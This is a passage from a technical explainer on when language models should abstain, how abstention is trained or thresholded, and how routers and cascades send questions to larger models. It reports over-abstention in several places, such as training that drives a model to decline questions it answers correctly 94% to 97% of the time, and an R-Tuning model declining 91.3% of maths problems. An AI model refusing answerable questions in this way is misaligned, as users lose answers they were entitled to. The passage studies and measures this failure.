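GPT-4o's abstentions were also poorly targeted. It declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Its recalibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so an external threshold on that confidence should have done much better at the same coverage.

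Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with 25 where the preference was weak, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding this difference as the model processed new questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is strong evidence that shifting the activations in this direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence about confidence in being right, because the researchers defined the direction partly by how likely the model was to abstain. Between the least and most cautious settings, coverage fell from 93% to 33.5%, while accuracy on answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. The extra caution therefore removed about one wrong answer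 for every two questions declined, hardly more than declining at random would have.

Models also follow stated thresholds imprecisely. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only above a given confidence, it was much more cautious than instructed. According to the fitted formula, a stated threshold of 46% made it abstain half the time when its confidence was 80%, and a stated threshold of 80% worked like one of about 99%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings. At a stated threshold of 100%, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

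### Training a model to abstain

An early training method, *R-Tuning* (2023), teaches a model to express uncertainty about questions it can't answer. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the model first answers each training question. It then learns to write the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, a response of "I am unsure" counts as an abstention. The labels record whether the model answered correctly before training, so they can go out of date as it learns.

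Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning instead, which rewards the model's own replies as it trains. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several replies to each question, and the method compares each reward r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If a group has three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +1.73, so the model learns to decline such questions. If the three answers are right instead, the abstention has an advantage of −1.73. With a reward that treats abstentions as wrong answers, the first group would give no training signal. Wei and colleagues found that training with such a reward soon eliminated abstention.

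Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents in the prompt, training reduced the share of CRAG test questions that Llama answered wrongly from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share it answered correctly from 48.8% to 56.6%. A threshold applied outside the model can't raise the share of correct answers, because it never changes an answer. Without documents, the gain came only from abstaining. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, the share of questions Llama answered wrongly fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 32.1% to 31.0%.

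### Why trained answer rates collapse

The abstention reward should let a trainer choose how cautious the model becomes. Under the cost rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining imply thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Wei and colleagues found that coverage on CRAG fell from 84.6% to 76.0% and then 66.3% as the reward rose through these values. But when Zhang and colleagues applied TruthRL to three models and three question sets without documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine cases. With a reward of −1, which scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, one of these models answered nearly everything. Its coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and raising the reward further had little effect.

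In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four abstentions and one wrong answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4. The rewards have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−4 + 0.8) / 1.6 = −2. With a penalty of 1, the advantage is still −2, and a lone right answer would always get +2. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect when answers are rare. The model learns to answer whenever its success probability is above 0.5, although a penalty of 4 should give a threshold of 0.8.

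The same arithmetic probably explains the sudden drop at −0.9. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +2 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9.

Che and colleagues also show how training can drive coverage towards zero. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, ln(a / (1 − a)). For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

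a(1 − a) × [expected score from answering − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If each question had its own v, training would lead to roughly the right decisions. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions, so if answering loses points on average, training can also make it decline questions it would answer correctly. As a falls, the factor a(1 − a) shrinks, from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.01. This weakens the effects of both the reward and the penalty, so a can get stuck near zero.

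In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 questions that the model could reliably answer. When forced to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

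A model collapses into near-total refusal only if its average success probability is below the threshold that the penalty implies. TruthRL's penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 0.5. Before training, Llama with documents got 53% of its attempted answers to the CRAG test questions right, which may be why it didn't collapse. But Qwen without documents got only 39% right and still answered a third of the questions after training, so a low success rate doesn't always lead to collapse.

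Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold only when the system is in use. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the reported confidence, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − s)²

The first term is needed because the rest can reward wrong answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, but it would average 1 if it deliberately answered wrongly and reported a confidence of 0. An α above 1 removes this incentive. In three runs with α = 2, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy and calibration also improved. A linear probe read the confidence from the model's activations, so these runs don't show whether confidence written in words would work as well.

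### Answering better or abstaining better

Training can reduce wrong answers either by improving the answers or by choosing better which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. Let r₀ be the error rate before any abstention and c the coverage. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Answering ability, G_ans, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

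Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method declines 40 questions, including 30 of the ones the model got wrong. G_dis is 75%. If the other answers stay the same, 10 of the remaining 60 are wrong, so selective risk is 16.7%. If training also corrects a net 3 answers, G_ans is 3/60, or 5%, and selective risk falls to 11.7%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL and to external thresholds on the untrained models, at the same coverage. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True), where the model judges its own answer, and 59.5% for average token log-probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%.

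This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a separate selector. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS). They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. UCPO is a later reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives the mean selective risk at each trained model's coverage.

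| Method compared | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.45% | 31.22% | 27.27% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than UCPO. A threshold on the untrained model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO.

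How TAPS compares with TruthRL depends on the model. TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. It led by 5.05 points on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but trailed by an average of 0.30 points on the other two models. On PopQA with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, TruthRL with an abstention reward of 0 had a selective risk of 27.9%, compared with 30.8% for TAPS.

Accuracy training can also damage the confidence scores that a selector uses. For Llama, the AUROC of semantic entropy, P(True) and log-probability often fell substantially after training. Probes held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to the trained model. An operator who updates a model should also fit a new probe.

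### A selector on new questions

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training with selection in one model, Qwen3-14B. Each question came with a required threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the probability of being right is above τ. They trained on trivia questions and tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

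They trained their selector, a small set of extra weights, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict whether an answer was right. They compared it with a recalibrated P(True) score from the original model. The table averages coverage over the two thresholds and pools the errors.

| Method | Trivia: coverage | Trivia: risk | Trivia: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
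| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On trivia, the selector gave more answers than P(True) and made fewer errors. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where P(True) accepted only 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector accepted 20.9%. At 0.65, the two had about the same coverage, but selective risk was 16.2% with the selector and 23.0% with P(True).

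The four versions of reinforcement learning gave no consistent benefit, and changing the random seed could reverse the differences between them. Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions per run, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. They identify one obstacle, which arises when every reply in a group is an answer. Changing τ then shifts every reward by the same amount, and comparing rewards within the group cancels the shift, so the model can't learn from it.

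The selector's gains on trivia only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a set of questions from real Google searches. It ranked answers much better than P(True) there, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but still scored below a system that never answers. At τ = 0.65, answering is worthwhile only if at most 35% of accepted answers are wrong, but 45.7% were. The selector had not been recalibrated after the trivia questions. The exact-match grading also made the results look somewhat worse by rejecting correct answers that weren't listed. Correcting the grades of a sample of answers raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show whether answering was worthwhile.

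### The case for training

Training still has advantages. TruthRL had a lower mean risk than an external threshold on the untrained model (27.45% compared with 31.22%), and it needs no extra samples or separate selector after training. An operator who prefers a selector can also start from a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe added to the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage.

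Training can also carry over to other kinds of question. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG also improved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, its right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained separately on each question set they tested, so their results don't show whether TAPS would transfer.

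If an operator can train the model and needs to adjust its answer rate, the evidence favours training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a selector. If one answer rate is enough and the service has to stay simple, training with TruthRL is a reasonable choice.

### Abstaining too often

A system that abstains too often can look safe, since both selective risk and the number of wrong answers may fall. With the plain "I don't know" prompt, GPT-5 mini had a selective risk of 22.0%, its lowest on PopQA, but it gave only 47% of the answers it could get right, compared with 81% with I-CALM.

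R-Tuning gives a more extreme example. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG with their own version of the method, which makes "I don't know" the correct reply to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, the trained model declined 91.3% of problems, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG answers also cut the share solved, to 16.3%, so some of the drop may come from damage to the model's arithmetic rather than over-abstention.

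During training, a model that learns to refuse everything can appear to be improving, because its average reward rises to zero if answering everything loses points. Trainers should therefore track coverage on questions that the model is known to answer well. Once a system is in use, an operator can ask for a best guess on a sample of declined questions, as Zong and colleagues did, and count how many right answers the system withheld.

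### What to show instead of an answer

When the system abstains, its message should fit the reason. It can ask for a missing detail or point out a false premise. If the model is unsure, the system can say that it has no reliable answer and offer to pass the question on. Şenol compares this to a doctor referring a patient to a specialist. A single confidence score isn't enough to choose between these messages, because it hardly separates unanswerable questions from ones the model gets wrong.

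A partial answer may also help. Zhang and colleagues' grading rules are a sensible standard. A reply counts as an abstention if it gives one of two requested names correctly and says the other is unknown. A false claim counts as wrong even if it begins with "I think".

Another option is to show the withheld answer as a guess, though its usefulness depends on how often such answers are right. The I-CALM results imply that the best guesses after an abstention were right about 20% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 22% for Gemini and 10% for Llama, so most users would be better off without them. On TruthfulQA, however, ordinary prompting correctly answered 69% of the questions that Chain-of-Self-Questioning declined.

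The cost rule can set a separate threshold for guesses. Suppose an answer presented as fact scores 1 if right and −4 if wrong, while a clearly marked guess scores 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 5p − 4 as a fact and p − 0.5 as a guess. The system should then state answers above 0.875 as fact, show those between 0.5 and 0.875 as guesses, and withhold the rest. In the 1,000-question example, it would show the bands that were right 85% and 65% of the time as guesses and withhold the band that was right 37% of the time. Guesses have smaller gains and losses here on the assumption that users rely on them less than on plain answers, which none of these experiments tested.

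## Sending hard questions to a larger model

If the system passes a doubtful question to a larger model instead of abstaining, the user may get a right answer, or a hallucinated one that abstaining would have prevented.

### Routers and cascades

A router picks a model from the question alone, so the operator pays for the router's own computation and for one answer.

In a cascade, the small model answers every question first. If its answer scores below the threshold, the larger model answers from scratch, so the operator pays for both models and the user waits for both.

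Let c_S and c_L be the costs per question of the small and the larger model, and φ the share of questions that the larger model answers. Leaving out the cost of the router and the score, the average costs are

router: (1 − φ) · c_S + φ · c_L

cascade: c_S + φ · c_L

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit and takes 2 seconds per question, the larger one costs 25 units and takes 10 seconds, and 20% of questions go to the larger one. The router then averages 5.8 units and 3.6 seconds per question, and the cascade averages 6.0 units and 4.0 seconds. With a price gap this wide, the cascade is only slightly more expensive than the router, and it can use the small model's finished answer to decide whether to escalate. Its main drawback is that users with escalated questions wait 12 seconds instead of 10.

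These savings depend on hard questions using about as many tokens as easy ones. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) calculate that when the larger model costs 25 times as much per token, a router that sends it 2% of questions cuts costs by a factor of about 17. If each of those questions uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the factor drops to 1.46.

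A router also has to tell easy questions from hard ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. In another of their examples, the small model is right 90% of the time, the larger one is right 99% of the time, and the router can't distinguish between questions. To reach 98% accuracy, it must send 89% of questions to the larger model, which cuts costs by a factor of only 1.12.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) credits FrugalGPT (2023) with introducing cascades that call models in order of price and stop when a trained scorer accepts an answer. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two routers from 2024. Hybrid LLM predicts how much better the expensive model's answer would be and sends the question to that model if the gap is large enough. RouteLLM learns from people's votes between pairs of answers.

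### Which questions to escalate

It seems natural to send the hardest questions to the larger model, but those aren't the ones where it helps most. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, show this with the Rasch formula. If the larger model has ability θ_L and the small one θ_S, escalating a question of difficulty b raises the chance of a right answer by

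gain = σ(θ_L − b) − σ(θ_S − b)

where σ is the logistic function. The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is the same at x and −x and gets smaller further from 0. The gain peaks where the two terms have equal slopes, so θ_L − b must equal −(θ_S − b), which gives

b = (θ_L + θ_S) / 2

If the larger model has an ability of 2 and the small model an ability of 0, handing over a question raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.46 at difficulty 1 but by only 0.10 at difficulties −2 and 4. The small model already answers 88% of questions correctly at difficulty −2, and the larger model answers only 12% correctly at difficulty 4.

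This assumes the system must answer. If it can abstain, the larger model has to do better than both the small model's answer and abstaining. The last column of the table shows how much the larger model improves on the better of those two options, before subtracting its running cost. It applies the cost rule with c = 4, so a wrong answer cancels four right ones.

| Difficulty | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain in accuracy | Gain in score |
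|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| −1.39 | 80% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 0.10 | −3.40 |

The best questions to escalate are now those with a difficulty of −1.39, where the small model is right 80% of the time, the threshold below which it abstains. Escalating raises accuracy most at difficulty 1, but the larger model is still wrong too often there, so the system should abstain.

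The 1,000-question example leads to a similar conclusion. With c = 4, the small model answered the questions in its three most confident bands and abstained on the other two. Suppose a larger model would correctly answer 160 of the 200 questions in the fourth band and 100 of the 200 in the fifth.

| Policy | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 100% | 760 | 240 | 24.0% | −200 |
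| Abstain on the two weakest bands | 60% | 556 | 44 | 7.3% | 380 |
| Larger model answers both | 100% | 816 | 184 | 18.4% | 80 |
| Larger model answers the fourth only | 80% | 716 | 84 | 10.5% | 380 |
| As above, withholding its doubtful half | 70% | 651 | 49 | 7.0% | 455 |

Escalating both bands results in 184 wrong answers being shown, compared with 44 under abstention. Escalating only the fourth band results in 84, fewer than the 114 the small model alone would show at the same 80% coverage. But the larger model is right exactly 80% of the time in that band, which is the break-even point for c = 4, so its running cost makes escalation slightly worse than abstaining. With c = 2, escalating the fourth band would score 548, compared with 468 for abstaining.

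The last row assumes a score can split the larger model's 200 answers into a confident half with 95 right and a doubtful half with 65 right. Withholding the doubtful half gives higher coverage and slightly lower selective risk than abstaining on both bands. In this example, most of the benefit of escalating comes from this second check.

### Evidence that routing saves money

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router from probes that predict each model's success before it answers. Their pool had two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, and each final answer was a majority vote over five attempts. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. On AIME 2025, it matched that model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it used the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which got 94.5% right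 for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 94.4% right for $2.40.

The MATH result is the most convincing of the three, because the probes worked well there and the test was far larger than AIME 2025. The GSM8K saving came from finding one cheap model that suits the whole dataset, which an operator could do once without a router. The researchers varied the weight on cost to trace a range of costs and accuracies, so an operator who has to fix that weight in advance may save less. Their random baseline chose among all five settings with equal probability, and a random mix of the best two would have been harder to beat.

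*VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) has a model write an analysis of the skills each question needs. The router finds the 30 past questions with the most similar analyses and picks the model with the best record on them, after allowing for cost. On RouterBench, a set of recorded answers from many models, the router got 75.0% right at a cost of 3.80. Always using the largest model got 77.2% at 6.67, and always using the smallest got 30.5% at 0.09. Choosing randomly between those two models at the router's cost would get about 57% right. A mix that included a good mid-priced model might have come closer to the router's score, and the reported costs leave out writing the analyses.

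Feng and colleagues report that learned routers scored 14.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single model. Their tests used 18 models and included long conversations, video and time series as well as ordinary questions. Always choosing the largest model was the most expensive policy but gave mediocre results, because smaller models often succeeded where the largest one failed. Routing can therefore raise accuracy when the models in the pool have different strengths. No router was best in every setting, and simpler ones did better on tight budgets.

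### The routing plateau

Two large audits in 2026 were much less favourable. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and compared them with a perfect router, which gets a question right whenever at least one model in the pool does. Even the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of it.

The top five methods also performed much alike, differing by an average of 0.22 points. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, simply looks up similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. Hybrid LLM came last, averaging 66.1% accuracy against the leader's 77.0%, but it was originally designed to choose between only two models and these pools were larger.

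Questions that at most about 30% of the models answered correctly accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap, depending on the benchmark, though they made up only 8.5% to 43% of the questions. On these questions, the routers mostly kept choosing the model with the best overall record, even though that model was often wrong and another would have been right. The routers had learned which models are good in general, but little about which model would succeed on a particular question.

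Routers improved only slightly with more training data and a larger network. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371, used a larger network to process the questions and trained the whole network for routing. The average accuracy of eight routers rose from 68.1% to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the perfect router.

The perfect router is a partly unfair standard because it benefits from luck. If nine models each guess among four options, at least one is right 92% of the time. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by counting a model as right only if most of its ten attempts were right. The perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between attempts explains little of the gap. However, a model that consistently picks the right option by luck would still pass this check.

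For about 17% of the questions on the same benchmark, no model gave a correct answer. Even a perfect router would show users a wrong answer to each of these unless the system could also abstain or ask a person.

### Commercial routers and random choice

By August 2026, routing had become a large business. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives access to hundreds of models, for more than $8 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists vendors that claim savings of 20% to 30%. Fortune's *why every company wants an ai model router right now* (2026) describes firms that want routers so they can switch providers if they suddenly lose access to a model, a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure.

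OpenAI tried routing on a much larger scale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for ChatGPT users. In December 2025, it ended automatic switching for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. By August 2026, according to Axios, the leading labs had launched menus that let users select a model or a level of intelligence themselves.

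Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They recorded which model each router chose, then ran that model themselves and graded its answer. For comparison, they chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's. None of the routers beat the random choice, and 13 of the 14 settings were significantly worse. The table shows one setting for each router.

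| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Right | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 points |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 points |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 points |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 points |
| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 points |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 points |

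The vLLM router, the only one within the margin of error, had been fitted to the researchers' own training questions.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. A random mix of the two that cost $10 per 1,000 questions got 81.2% right, slightly more than the Nadir router did for about $120. Google had released Flash less than two weeks before the test and some routers didn't offer it yet, so Wang and colleagues compared those routers with a random mix of two slightly older GPT-5.6 models. In this fairer comparison, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the random mix and the other nine were still worse.

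The routers' choices also depended little on difficulty, which Wang and colleagues define as the share of their 26 models that fail a question. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a question's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, whether they were easy or hard.

A router wouldn't necessarily do better if it knew how hard each question was. Wang and colleagues simulated one that knew this exactly and sent the hardest questions to Opus 5. With Flash as the cheap model and a budget of $40 per 1,000 questions, it was about as accurate as a router that chose questions at random. With a much weaker cheap model, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, it was 6.4 points less accurate than random choice. The hardest questions tend to need the longest answers, so the same budget pays for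 fewer of them, and Opus 5 often gets them wrong too.

Escalating a fixed share of questions gave a similar result. With GPT-OSS-20B as the cheap model, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the second-hardest fifth of questions went to Opus 5 than when the hardest fifth did. This agrees with the Rasch calculation.

The audit was limited to English benchmark questions, one answer from each model to each question, and routers that saw single questions instead of conversations. But Wang and colleagues note that the RouterBench researchers also found, in 2024, that their learned routers struggled to beat random mixing.

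### A score that rewards escalation

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy and actual cost, encourages bad routing because a router can score well by using the strong model where it is cheapest. In their data, sending the fifth of questions with the shortest answers to Opus 5 gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per 1,000 questions. Sending the hardest fifth instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points and cost more than 60 times as much.

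They propose three changes:

1. Call a question hard if at least half of the models fail it. Then judge a router by the share of hard questions it escalates, and by its accuracy and cost on the remaining ones.
2. Charge each answer at the model's average cost instead of its actual cost.
3. Measure how well a router ranks questions by difficulty within each benchmark, so that recognising the benchmark earns nothing.

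The third change is sound, because a router that only recognises the type of question will fail when a familiar type contains both easy and hard ones. The second is more doubtful, because it stops routers from favouring short answers even though long ones cost the operator more.

The first change is a poor fit for a system meant to reduce hallucinated answers. It gives credit for escalating a hard question even if the larger model gets it wrong, and none for abstaining. In the Rasch example, a router would get full credit for escalating questions of difficulty 4, where 88% of the larger model's answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues defend the change by arguing that users would want the more capable model to attempt such questions, but they present this as a judgement and make the change optional. Users may well want that when a failed attempt does no harm, as with code they can test. The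 argument is much weaker for medical or legal questions, where users may not notice the error.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. They work for Fastino Labs, the parent company of Pioneer, which sells a router that was not among the six tested. Their audit makes competitors look bad, and their proposed score favours the kind of router they built for the paper. But they also report results that go against that interest. Their own two-model router was 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than random choice on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on. They also found that a router rarely needs more than two models, while Pioneer shows its product choosing among eight.

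Pioneer's own figures need the same scrutiny as its competitors'. It reports that, on a set of software tasks, it cost 32% less than always using Opus and achieved 95% of Opus's success rate. When it saved 62%, its success rate fell to 80% of Opus's. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that such percentages can hide a large rise in errors. If the best model is right 99% of the time, a system that keeps 95% of its accuracy is right 94.05% of the time, so the error rate rises from 1% to 5.95%. An operator who cares about hallucinated answers should ask a vendor how many wrong answers users were shown, and how the system compares with a random mix of the models at the same cost.

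### Cascades that can abstain

A cascade can avoid some of these problems because it sees an answer before it decides. In their 2024 paper, Zellinger and Thomson let every model in the chain do one of three things. With a success probability of p̂, an acceptance threshold of a and a lower rejection threshold of r, a model

- gives its answer if p̂ ≥ a
- passes the question on if r ≤ p̂ < a
- abstains for the whole system if p̂ < r

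Each model in the chain needs two thresholds except the last, which can only answer or abstain and needs one, so a chain of k models has 2k − 1 thresholds. The cost of a question includes every model it passes through. At the paper's prices of $0.30, $0.80 and $5.00 per million tokens for three Llama 3 models, a question that reaches the third model costs $6.10 per million tokens, compared with $5.00 if it is sent there directly.

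They also give a condition for when passing questions on beats assigning the same share at random. If D is 1 when the small model passes a question on and 0 otherwise, the change in the error rate is

ΔE = Cov(D, larger model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong)

Delegation helps when ΔE is negative, which requires that difficulty raise the small model's error rate more than the larger model's. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The small model gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, while the larger model gets 2% and 20% wrong. Sending the hard half to the larger model gives an overall error rate of 15%, compared with 20.5% for sending a random half. But if the small model's error rates are 20% and 95% and the larger model's are 2% and 80%, sending the hard half gives 50%, slightly worse than the 49.25% from sending a random half.

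On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the chain matched the largest model's trade-off between errors and abstentions for less than $3 per million tokens instead of $5. In a chain of two models, letting the smaller one abstain, instead of leaving that to the larger one, reduced cost by 7% and delay by 6%. This works because questions that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a larger one. However, the smaller model can still reject a question that the larger one would have answered correctly.

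These figures are probably optimistic, because Zellinger and Thomson picked the best thresholds from more than 50 million combinations. Their formula for the chain's error rate adds up the estimated chances of error instead of counting actual mistakes, so it can understate the error rate when a model is confident but wrong.

### Switching models partway through an answer

A cascade wastes computation when the small model writes a long answer that the system then discards. Shaikh proposes monitoring the small model as it writes and switching to the larger model as soon as the small one looks likely to fail.

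Suppose the small model will write T tokens and has written t. Each token costs κ, a switch costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and the larger model is right with probability q. If B is the current estimate that the small model will succeed, switching now is cheaper than letting it finish when

γ + (1 − q)L < (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L

which rearranges to

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

With q = 0.90, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and T = 40, the threshold is 0.83 after the first token and 0.75 at the end. This rule switches too early because it ignores the information gained by waiting. In a simulation where the small model succeeded 60% of the time, the rule switched to the larger model after one token on 62% of questions. The best policy kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then raised it to 0.75.

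Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the larger one (7 billion) solved 80.9%. The system estimated the chance of success from the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so a system that switches early relies on a less reliable estimate.

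| Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens, small model alone = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Switch after a finished answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Switch partway through | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The mid-answer policy switched on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It used fewer tokens because it stopped many failing answers early. But the comparison counts tokens from the larger and small models equally, so the saving in money would be smaller. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one kind of task.

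The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no rule for switching between the two could solve more than 83.3% of the tasks. Without an option to abstain, the user would get faulty code for the rest. Confident errors are another problem. When Shaikh's simulation made 30% of the failing answers look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system switched less often.

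If the system shows text as the model writes it, switching to the larger model partway means withdrawing text the user has already read. Holding the text back until the system has decided whether to switch avoids this, but the user waits longer.

### Searching for documents

The system can also run the question through a search engine and give the documents to the same model. This can help when the model lacks a fact that even a larger model may not know, as in the rodeo example. A search is much less likely to help when the model has the facts but reasons badly.

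Suppose the search finds a useful passage for 70% of questions, and the model is right 90% of the time with such a passage and 20% without one. Overall, the model is right 69% of the time. With c = 4, answering every question after a search scores −0.55 per question, worse than abstaining on all of them.

The system can do better by first checking whether the passage contains what the question needs, and answering only if it does. A perfect check would raise the score to 0.35, before any deduction for searching. A check that accepts 20% of useless passages and rejects 20% of useful ones gives a score of 0.10. The passage check in *You Only Pass Once* has a similar error rate on new datasets. Most of the loss comes from the 6% of questions where the check accepts a useless passage, because the model usually answers these wrongly.

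The system should estimate the chance of success again after a search, because the earlier estimate doesn't account for what the search found. If the retrieved passage doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, the system can search again with different words, abstain or try a larger model, though a larger model given the same passage may only write a more convincing wrong answer.

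## Sending questions to human reviewers

When neither a search nor a larger model produces a reliable enough answer, the system can send the question to a person. Reviewers are slow and expensive, so most services have to choose which questions to send them. Reviewers also get some of those questions wrong.

### When review reduces errors

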